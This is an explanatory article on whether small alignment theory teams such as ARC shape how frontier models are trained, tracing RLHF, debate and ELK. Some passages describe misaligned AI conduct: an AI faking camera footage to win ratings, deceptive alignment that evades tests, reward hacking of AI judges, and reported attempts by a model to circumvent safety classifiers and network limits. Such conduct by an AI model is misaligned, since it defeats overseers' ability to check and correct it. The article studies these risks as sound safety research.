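# Whether small theory teams can influence how frontier AI models are aligned

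## What small theory teams do and how frontier models are trained

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), work on it with their own staff and models. A few much smaller groups outside those companies work on it mainly with mathematics and conceptual argument. Each of these theory teams has between one and a few dozen researchers and trains no frontier models, so even a true and useful finding won't change a frontier model until someone at a developer applies it.

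The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the clearest example of a small theory team. Its founder, Paul Christiano, worked on OpenAI's safety team from January 2017 to January 2021 and began running ARC that March, according to his page *AI alignment*. *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021), which he published in April, said that ARC would focus on intent alignment and had a staff of one. Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it. A navigation program that sends a driver to the wrong town because it misread a map may still be aligned in this sense, but one that picks the wrong town because the detour earns it a better rating is not.

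The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its website that it expects modern machine learning to produce severe misalignment if companies scale it up far enough. ARC concedes that practitioners may adapt before anything catastrophic happens, but it wants methods ready further in advance.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has stayed tiny. It had two research staff when it posted *ARC is hiring!* in early 2022, and three permanent theorists when it later posted *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers and one person in operations, with Christiano as executive director. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (eregis, 2025) describes a two-week visit to ARC, which the visitor had known by reputation as unusually theoretical and abstract, even compared with other safety groups.

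### Rejecting an algorithm on paper

Much of that reputation probably comes from ARC's rule of dropping a proposed alignment algorithm as soon as its researchers can tell a plausible story in which it eventually fails. They can usually do this without building anything. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between inventing an algorithm and inventing a story in which it fails. He is concerned with egregious misalignment, in which a model strategically deceives people and resists correction. He also rejects any algorithm that would leave its users uncompetitive. This matters for influence because a developer under commercial pressure has little reason to adopt a method with a heavy alignment tax (the extra cost or lost performance that comes from aligning a model).

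His first worked example is human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos the second model would rate highly.

In the failure story, the predictive model becomes more accurate about the world than the raters are. One of the available plans quietly gains control of the cameras, by steps no human would recognise as dangerous, and makes them show false footage. That footage can look better than any real future, so the search selects the plan. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though he did not claim to know whether or when it would. He could find no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world, and under his rule that was enough reason to look for another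 algorithm.

Stories about how an algorithm could fail also have to be coherent. A later proposal, imitative generalization, has the AI search for models of the world that a person can understand. Christiano tried to find a case where it would fail by imagining an AI that simulates everything at the level of atoms, but this story was incoherent because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He found a milder version coherent, in which the AI reasons in terms that are alien to people, so he went back to repairing or replacing the algorithm.

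In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives this treatment. Many people told him this was far too optimistic, since surely any algorithm fails under some conditions. He replied in part that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often turn out either to be solvable or to have a clear reason why they aren't, and that a clear explanation of why alignment is impossible in some hard case would be valuable. He admitted that much of the rest of his reply was a "soup of optimistic intuitions".

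The algorithm in his first example is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Christiano helped to invent RLHF (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), and developers use it anyway. A method that fails the worst-case test can still be the best one currently available.

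### Between proof and experiment

A reader of Christiano's essay proposed a scale for how strictly researchers judge an alignment scheme. At the lax end, a lab accepts a scheme once someone can tell a story about how it works. A more careful lab looks hard for failures and stops when failure no longer seems the most likely outcome. ARC stops only when it can't find any plausible way for the scheme to fail. At the strict end, researchers want a written argument that the scheme cannot fail, built from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. The reader associated this standard with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older theory group. Christiano replied that the strict end seemed to him to be a further step in the same direction, and that the further one goes, the more he would expect experiments to take over from theory.

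He expects convincing arguments for safety, backed by some years of trying and failing to break the scheme, rather than a complete theory or a literal proof. The Alignment Research Center has similarly described the technical agenda as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which takes trained networks apart to see what they compute, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification.

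Most of the field's recent confidence comes from experimental work. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Researchers also deliberately build misaligned models in toy settings, where they can measure whether a remedy works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the field, still fears that there won't be time for this iteration. Christiano's worst-case method is a hedge against that possibility, because a scheme that works whatever networks turn out to be like does not depend on having several tries.

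ARC acknowledges that a team hedging in this way, by reasoning about every plausible model, may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ones. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, describes what could be an example of such structure in the same article. He says that training on human text gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. If he is right, developers may be able to build on that understanding, as Anthropic does when it trains a model towards written principles. A worst-case theorist can't rely on it, because it is easy to imagine a model that understands human values perfectly well and pursues something else.

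Christiano never thought theory would be enough. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. If an algorithm looked good on paper, researchers would still need to measure its running cost, because it matters greatly whether the aligned version costs 1.01 or 101 times as much to run as the unaligned one. He expected applied work to outweigh theory by orders of magnitude even if the theory succeeded. Much of that work requires access to frontier models, and most people with that access work for developers.

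### Where an outside idea could enter

Building a frontier model begins with **pretraining**, in which the developer trains a network to predict text from an enormous dataset, and the network acquires language and general knowledge. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, which the company then cleaned and filtered. The developer chooses the data, but an outsider could propose a different filter, which the company might try without giving the outsider access to its systems. ARC's proposal is more intrusive. It hopes to observe the network's structure as it forms during training, which requires someone to instrument the training run itself.

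**Post-training** turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare answers and pick the better one, a separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model towards answers the reward model scores highly. Anthropic pays crowd workers to make such choices, and says it trains towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. It says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, and then post-trained it towards that constitution.

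The company also decides what happens at this step. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described OpenAI halting its own work and rewriting its own rules. An outside idea adopted at this step would change what training rewards, which is the most direct way to alter a model's behaviour. Such an idea is also the hardest to get adopted, because the developer has to trust it with an expensive run.

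**Testing** overlaps with training. Anthropic tests several snapshots of the model from various points in training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, but outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, contributed results. A small group can influence testing more easily than training, because the developer can add a new test without changing how it trains the model. The developer still chooses which tests to run and how much weight to give each result.

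**Monitoring in use** starts before public release. While its staff were using Opus 5, Anthropic found the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Much rarer and more harmful behavior might never appear in a test of practical size. ARC's current mathematical work tries to address this problem by using a network's weights, instead of samples, to estimate how often it will misbehave. After launch, OpenAI relies on classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI runs these systems and sets their thresholds, but an outsider could supply a better detector or a reason to distrust the current one.

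The developer weighs all this evidence in the **release decision**. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, as do external experts when OpenAI thinks it appropriate. The company must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

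Outsiders have more influence here than the list of decision-makers suggests, because OpenAI designed the framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. They can also influence what counts as a good justification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses the safety case, which comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a theory team could produce a mathematical bound on some rare failure, the bound might serve as a premise in such an argument.

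ARC ultimately wants developers to train models against its estimates, but outside groups have the least say over training. Their best chances to influence developers come during testing and release.

### The 2021 plan for reaching developers

Asked in 2021 how ARC's work would lead to a better future, Christiano said ARC would look for algorithmic ideas, ideally a whole algorithm, that worked well in practice, that laboratories could adopt immediately, and that would leave the field better prepared for harder problems later. ARC would then demonstrate the ideas' value and try to get them adopted. He expected to do this by describing the ideas publicly, talking with people at the laboratories, helping those who were pressing laboratories to take alignment seriously decide what to ask for, and consulting for laboratories on implementation.

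He also had a fallback if adoption proved difficult. A proposal that alignment researchers broadly agreed on would at least give them something specific to advocate, and laboratories serious about alignment would know what to do. Beyond the initial projects, he hoped to offer well-justified advice on algorithms and deployment decisions. Some laboratories would take it because they cared, and others might adopt it as a recognised best practice, to look responsible to employees, funders, civil society or competitors.

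This account of persuasion is sensible, and it doesn't require developers to be selfless. But the whole main plan depends on its first condition, an algorithm that laboratories can use now. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) presents the current agenda as a backup plan in case more conventional methods fail. It is harder to persuade a busy developer to adopt a backup than an improvement, because the developer can wait to see whether the existing methods fail.

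### Four levels of uptake

"Influence" is too loose a term to assess on its own, so this reference uses the four levels of uptake below. They were devised for this reference and are not an established scale in the field.

An idea is *discussed* when researchers argue about it but nobody has put it to a working test. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good but came from the wrong mechanism, is at this level. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined conjecture.

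An idea is *tested in research* when someone has tried it and reported the result, but no released model depends on it. One example is ARC's algorithm for estimating the average output of randomly weighted networks more efficiently than sampling.

It is *used in production* when a developer applies it in training, testing or monitoring a model that customers use. RLHF qualifies. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic post-trained that model with a mix of RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges the outputs.

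It is *required before training or release* when a law or a developer's written policy forbids going ahead without it. Testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment has reached this level through frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces to METR's 2023 proposal. METR counts twelve such policies, and OpenAI credits METR's proposal by name. METR grew out of ARC's former evaluations team, so a small outside group can reach the top level, though METR did it with evaluations and policy proposals, not a theory team's mathematics. A company's own requirement is also weaker than a legal one, because the company can rewrite it.

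## Tracing how earlier theoretical ideas reached training

RLHF, debate, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are closer precedents than METR's evaluations for a theory team that hopes to change training. ELK is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its training would reward a more convenient answer. Christiano co-wrote the paper that launched each idea in its modern form, which makes the three easy to compare but means the whole sample comes from his career.

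Tracing an idea starts with the paper that proposed it and where its authors worked at the time. The next step is to find the first experiment, and the first model with real customers that depended on the idea. The last is to compare the released version with the original proposal, because the developer may have kept the cheap part and left out the part that mattered for safety.

It is often hard to tell whether a team got its idea from earlier work. A citation shows only that the team had heard of the work. The evidence is stronger if the team says it followed the earlier method, or if the same person worked on both projects. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, since two groups with the same problem can easily find the same answer.

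### RLHF took five years to reach customers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good performance but can't easily write a rule to score it. Two of the six authors worked at OpenAI, three worked at DeepMind, and one listed no employer.

In this early version of RLHF, a person compares two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The reward model scores every moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

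exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If two clips have the same total reward, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A clip that leads by one unit has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two units raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these percentages fit the choices people made. As the agent improves, people compare new clips of its behaviour.

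On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents that had trained on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert the agent never got past the first level. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour. This result is more persuasive because nobody had a good scoring rule for backflips. Each human-feedback result on the robotics tasks comes from a single run, so that evidence is weaker than it looks.

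Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors, from 2012 and 2014, which had tried it on much simpler tasks. Their own contribution was to scale the approach up and make it cheap. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of earlier versions of the model. The team used about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the team penalised the model for drifting too far from the version trained on the written answers,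 to make it less able to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The final training took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Scores on several public language benchmarks fell at first, an effect called an alignment tax, but mixing some pretraining text back in recovered most of the loss. RLHF was cheap and customers liked the results, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to use it whatever it thought about long-run safety.

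OpenAI did not carry over everything from the 2017 work to InstructGPT. In 2017 the researchers had gathered comparisons throughout training. When they tested gathering them only at the start, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept the ball in play indefinitely. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had learned only from written answers, with a smaller share from models already in reinforcement learning. The 2017 researchers had also hoped to make powerful systems serve complex human values. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model with a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

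Developers now use two related methods alongside RLHF in post-training. In mathematics and programming, they can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that post-training for work that is harder to check still relies heavily on human labels or on ratings from another model. An AI judge is cheaper than a person, but a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's errors and collect reward for bad answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and debate is a possible remedy.

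### Debate and the argument from complexity theory

RLHF works only if the judge can recognise a good answer. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed a way round this. Two AI agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The proposal depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the human's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The human can now decide by judging one small claim about passports.

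Their mathematical argument replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If one AI supplies evidence for the judge to check, the judge can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If Alice's evidence must also survive every possible reply from Bob, the judge can handle a class one step higher, and each further round adds another step. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

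Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a 300-digit number. She also has to state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They then halve that part of the range and repeat the process. After about a thousand halvings they reach a single number, which the judge can test for primality without having to count any primes.

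Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem describes which answers a debate could certify, but not how a model would learn to give them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of the theory.

In the small 2018 experiment, two players saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels chosen at random the judge was right 59.4% of the time, and with six pixels from a debate it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of this gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.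 The players used a search algorithm with full access to the judge, so the experiment didn't test whether models could learn to debate.

### The flaw in recursive debate

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor the number to identify it, and RSA encryption relies on that being too hard. Bob therefore loses the debate even though he knows that Alice is wrong.

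Researchers had already run into obfuscated arguments in practice by 2020. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, designed debates that an honest player could win with a polynomial amount of computing. Their solution requires the players to write out the complete argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining in advance why every line works, so this version loses the brevity that made debate attractive.

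*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restored the short debates by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round the judge checks it. If Alice is right about the direction, her reward grows with the size of Bob's error.

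If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little. She can no longer win the debate by hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it herself.

By the theorem, Bob can do this with computing power not too far above Alice's, but the bound on that power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so each step has to split the problem into very few subclaims.

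Alice's argument also has to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of flipping between true and false. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion flips is then at most ρ times ε. For example, if two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable ones to change the majority, so ρ = 4. An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate that is d levels deep. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth of the largest single reward. This is only a lower bound, but a reward that small would provide very little training signal. If Alice is right but has only unstable arguments, she loses, which makes the protocol cautious but somewhat less useful.

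The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three more theorists, from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error and joined as co-authors on the July 2026 revision. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies a further weakness, which is that the guarantees hold only on average over many questions and assume a weaker kind of equilibrium between the players than the earlier work did. That paper's protocol gives worst-case guarantees for the same class of stable problems and is simpler to run.

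### Debate as a training signal

Experiments with language moved more slowly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first studies, in 2022, human debaters argued over questions about long texts but did not significantly help the judges. A 2023 study found that skilled human debaters helped judges but GPT-4 did not. Results in 2024 were good when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and mixed otherwise.

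Elasky and colleagues studied when debate works. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles, and compared debate with a setup in which the judge heard only from the model that had proposed the answer. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three of the five pairings and had no effect on the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which extra rounds allow a judge who can only check simple evidence to solve PSPACE problems.

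Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, went further and trained a model with debate. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. In the baseline, the judge read the model's solution to a mathematics problem and decided whether to reward it. In the debate version, the model also acted as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

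The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The two-point gain is modest, but it matters more that accuracy held up as training went on, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues also found that an even weaker judge was easier to fool and that an extra round of debate could compensate, which gives the original theory some support.

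The result depended on a word limit. Without one, the critic's answers grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer and conceded that this sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself properly. A separate 2026 experiment by Wells and others on easier mathematics problems raised accuracy, but its critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls preventing such exploitation an open challenge.

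DeepMind almost certainly got the idea from earlier theoretical work. Kenton and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal for their game, and their co-author Jonah Brown-Cohen led the theoretical work on obfuscation. But hardly any of the complexity theory made it into the training run, which had no recursive subclaims, no probabilities from an estimator and no human judge.

None of these papers reports using debate to train a model that customers use. Developers don't publish their full training recipes, so one may be using debate privately. On the public evidence, debate has been at the research stage for eight years.

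### Asking a model what it knows

Christiano, by then running ARC, published the ELK report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in December 2021. They returned to the problem of faked camera footage, this time with an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the security camera. The AI may still represent the theft somewhere in its network, so the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

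They could train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the first model's internal activity. They would have to train it on cases where people already know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those: a direct translator, which reports what the first model has worked out about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage. The two disagree only when the footage fools people, and nobody can label those cases correctly.

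The report describes several fixes, but each fails ARC's worst-case test because there is a possible scenario in which it doesn't work. The owners could give the labellers better tools and AI assistants, but the AI might still know something they couldn't discover. They could favour simpler reporters, but imitating a person may be simpler than translating if the AI thinks in unfamiliar concepts. They could favour faster reporters, on the theory that simulating a person takes a lot of computing, but translation might take even more.

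A year later Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and three co-authors tried to find a model's knowledge without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, presents each yes-or-no question twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". A small classifier reads the network's activations and gives each version a probability of being true. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

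(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes uncertainty, adding 0.25 for a pair of 0.5s but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Across six models and ten datasets, the method beat simply asking the model by about four percentage points on average.

In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a classifier can pass this test without detecting what the model knows. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning Paris, a classifier gets a perfect score by answering "yes" to every question with the property and "no" to the rest. They also added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, and the classifier often learned to detect the word instead of the answer. People's mistaken beliefs can also be consistent, so a human simulator could pass the same test,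 and ELK's original difficulty remained.

Burns moved to OpenAI, where he and his colleagues published their work on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023. They used a weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors and tested whether a strong model could learn from its flawed labels without copying its mistakes. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two on language tasks. Adding a term to the training loss that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers brought it close to GPT-3.5's level. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. The analogy to human supervision is also imperfect, because a model trained on much of the internet may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitates GPT-2's.

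In June 2025 Anthropic introduced an algorithm for eliciting skills from pretrained models without supervision. It searches for a set of answers that the model finds logically consistent and can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. Burns and Jan Leike, who had worked on RLHF in 2017, were among the authors. The method did as well as training on correct labels in checking mathematics answers and in truthfulness. The researchers also used it to train an experimental assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant beat a version trained with human labels.

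The paper reports two limits of the method. It can only bring out concepts that already stand out to the model, and it did no better than chance on an arbitrary preference, invented for the test, for poems that mention the sun. It also struggles with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into the model's context at once. In March 2026 Anthropic published further stress tests on datasets meant to capture difficulties that such methods would probably meet in real use.

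### Which later work owes a debt to ELK

Citations document some of these links. The weak-to-strong paper cites the ELK report and discusses the risk, described there, that a strong model will simulate its supervisor. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 work by Christiano and others, almost certainly the ELK report, for research on how well instruction-following will generalise as models improve. Their paper appeared about three months after the report, so the idea reached OpenAI quickly. But InstructGPT was already finished, so the report can't have changed how OpenAI trained it.

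Chen, Wen and Kirchner also cite the report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, as an example of a problem they chose not to work on. They had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, and measured progress on public benchmarks. They classed ELK as hard to supervise because no objective benchmark can establish whether a solution works. Researchers therefore can't show developers an improved score, which may be one reason ELK has spread as a description of a problem and not as a training method.

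ELK's influence on contrast-consistent search is harder to trace. The two share a goal and much of their vocabulary, so some influence is likely, but researchers had plenty of other reasons to want to know what a language model believes. Anthropic's 2025 algorithm is less closely related, and its clearest connection to the earlier work is Burns, who worked on the question at Berkeley and then OpenAI before collaborating with Anthropic's researchers. None of these experiments solves ELK in the worst case, and no developer has publicly said that a released model depends on a solution.

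### Whether ideas travel only with insiders

| Idea | Highest documented level of uptake | Delay | Were its authors inside a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (2017) | Used in production | About 5 years | Yes, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Debate (2018) | Tested in research | 8 years so far without documented production use | Yes, at OpenAI |
| ELK (2021) | Discussed; related methods tested in research | Nearly 5 years so far without documented production use | No |

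This table doesn't show that an idea reaches training only if its authors work for a developer. Two of the three ideas came from insiders and only one of the three reached production, so there would be a two-in-three chance that the successful idea was an insider's even if it made no difference where the authors worked. Debate also had insiders behind it from the beginning, but it did not reach production.

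The history of RLHF counts against the strong claim that ideas have to come from inside a developer, since Akrour and his co-authors published the basic approach years before OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up. METR's evaluations also came from outside. The weaker claim that someone inside a developer has to adopt the idea fits all of these cases, but it is close to true by definition, because only the developer can train its models. It leaves open whether the inventor has to work there or can persuade someone who does.

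RLHF's success has other explanations. It fixed a problem that customers could see, and it added less than 2% to computing costs. ELK concerns a failure that people may not notice until models contain knowledge that nobody can check. ELK is also the youngest of the three ideas, and RLHF took about five years to reach training.

The historical record is also skewed toward ideas that people still discuss. If an OpenAI team spent two weeks on an alignment idea in 2019 and gave up, it may never have written a paper, so insiders will look more successful than they were. If a developer borrowed an outsider's idea without citing it, the record will understate outsiders' influence. Secrecy can also make insiders look less successful by hiding methods of theirs that developers use.

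A fair test would list every alignment proposal published in some period, such as 2016 to 2020, record where the authors worked, and only then look up what became of each proposal. Without such a study, a funder can't use RLHF, debate and ELK to work out how much less an outside team's work is worth. The three histories still suggest asking any outside team who at a developer would run the first experiment, and what result would persuade that person to run a second.

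## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

ELK gave researchers no score to improve, and for years the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own mathematical work had no particular benchmark for progress either, as Eric Neyman acknowledges in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. In 2025 ARC adopted the goal of predicting a neural network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running the network with the same amount of computing. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that they had beaten that benchmark for one simple kind of network with random weights.

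### What sampling costs

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is one of the simplest neural networks. Its input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With two hidden layers and tables of weights W1, W2 and W3, the whole network is

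M(x) = W3 ReLU(W2 ReLU(W1 x)).

A network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of hidden layers. Language models contain MLPs, but they also have other parts that ARC's result doesn't cover.

The expected output of a network M is the average of M(x) over inputs x from a stated distribution, with the weights held fixed. The usual way to estimate it is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N inputs at random, runs the network on each, and averages the outputs. The standard measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. If a single output has variance σ², the sum of N independent outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the mean squared error is σ²/N. The typical error is the square root of that, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

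If the input to a single ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and the average of its squared output is 1/2. The variance of the output is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. Estimating the average output by sampling, with a standard error of 0.001, takes 0.341/0.001², or about 341,000 draws. Integration gives the exact average without sampling.

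Sampling is least efficient for rare events. The Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The chance that all three hold is 10^-18, so someone running the whole system on random inputs would need about 10^18 samples to see it happen once. But someone who has worked out from the system's internals that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about a million samples per condition, or three million in total.

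Three million draws is the minimum, since a million draws per condition would produce it only once on average and would miss it 37% of the time. Estimating each probability to within about 10% takes 100 million draws per condition, which is still billions of times fewer than sampling the joint event would take. This reduction depends entirely on the claim that the conditions are independent. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

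### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that understanding a network's structure can always replace sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle (MSP). Its average-case form covers networks with random weights. For any architecture and any number of samples N, there should be a mechanistic estimator that takes no more computing than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor, and satisfies

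average of (estimate − true mean)² ≤ (average variance of one output) / N,

where both averages are over the random weights. The right-hand side is the error of N samples. The estimator may do badly on a few unlucky networks as long as it does well enough on the rest.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The working rule of Mike Winer, a researcher there, is never to assume that input-output behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. Under this rule, a model's low error on 100 random inputs is no reason to think its average error is low. The rule also covers the model's parts, so nobody may conclude that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 samples. Winer's reason is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well whenever it might be under test. Such a model could pass any test that judges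 its unseen behaviour by its observed behaviour.

Winer illustrates the rule with prime factors. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2^30, which is about 1.07 billion. Suppose 1,000 of them are checked, and 600 have an even number of factors and 400 an odd number. A sampler divides the total score of 200 by the 1,000 numbers checked and estimates 0.2. His mechanistic estimator presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's. It therefore counts every unchecked number as zero and divides 200 by 1.07 billion, which gives about 0.0000002.

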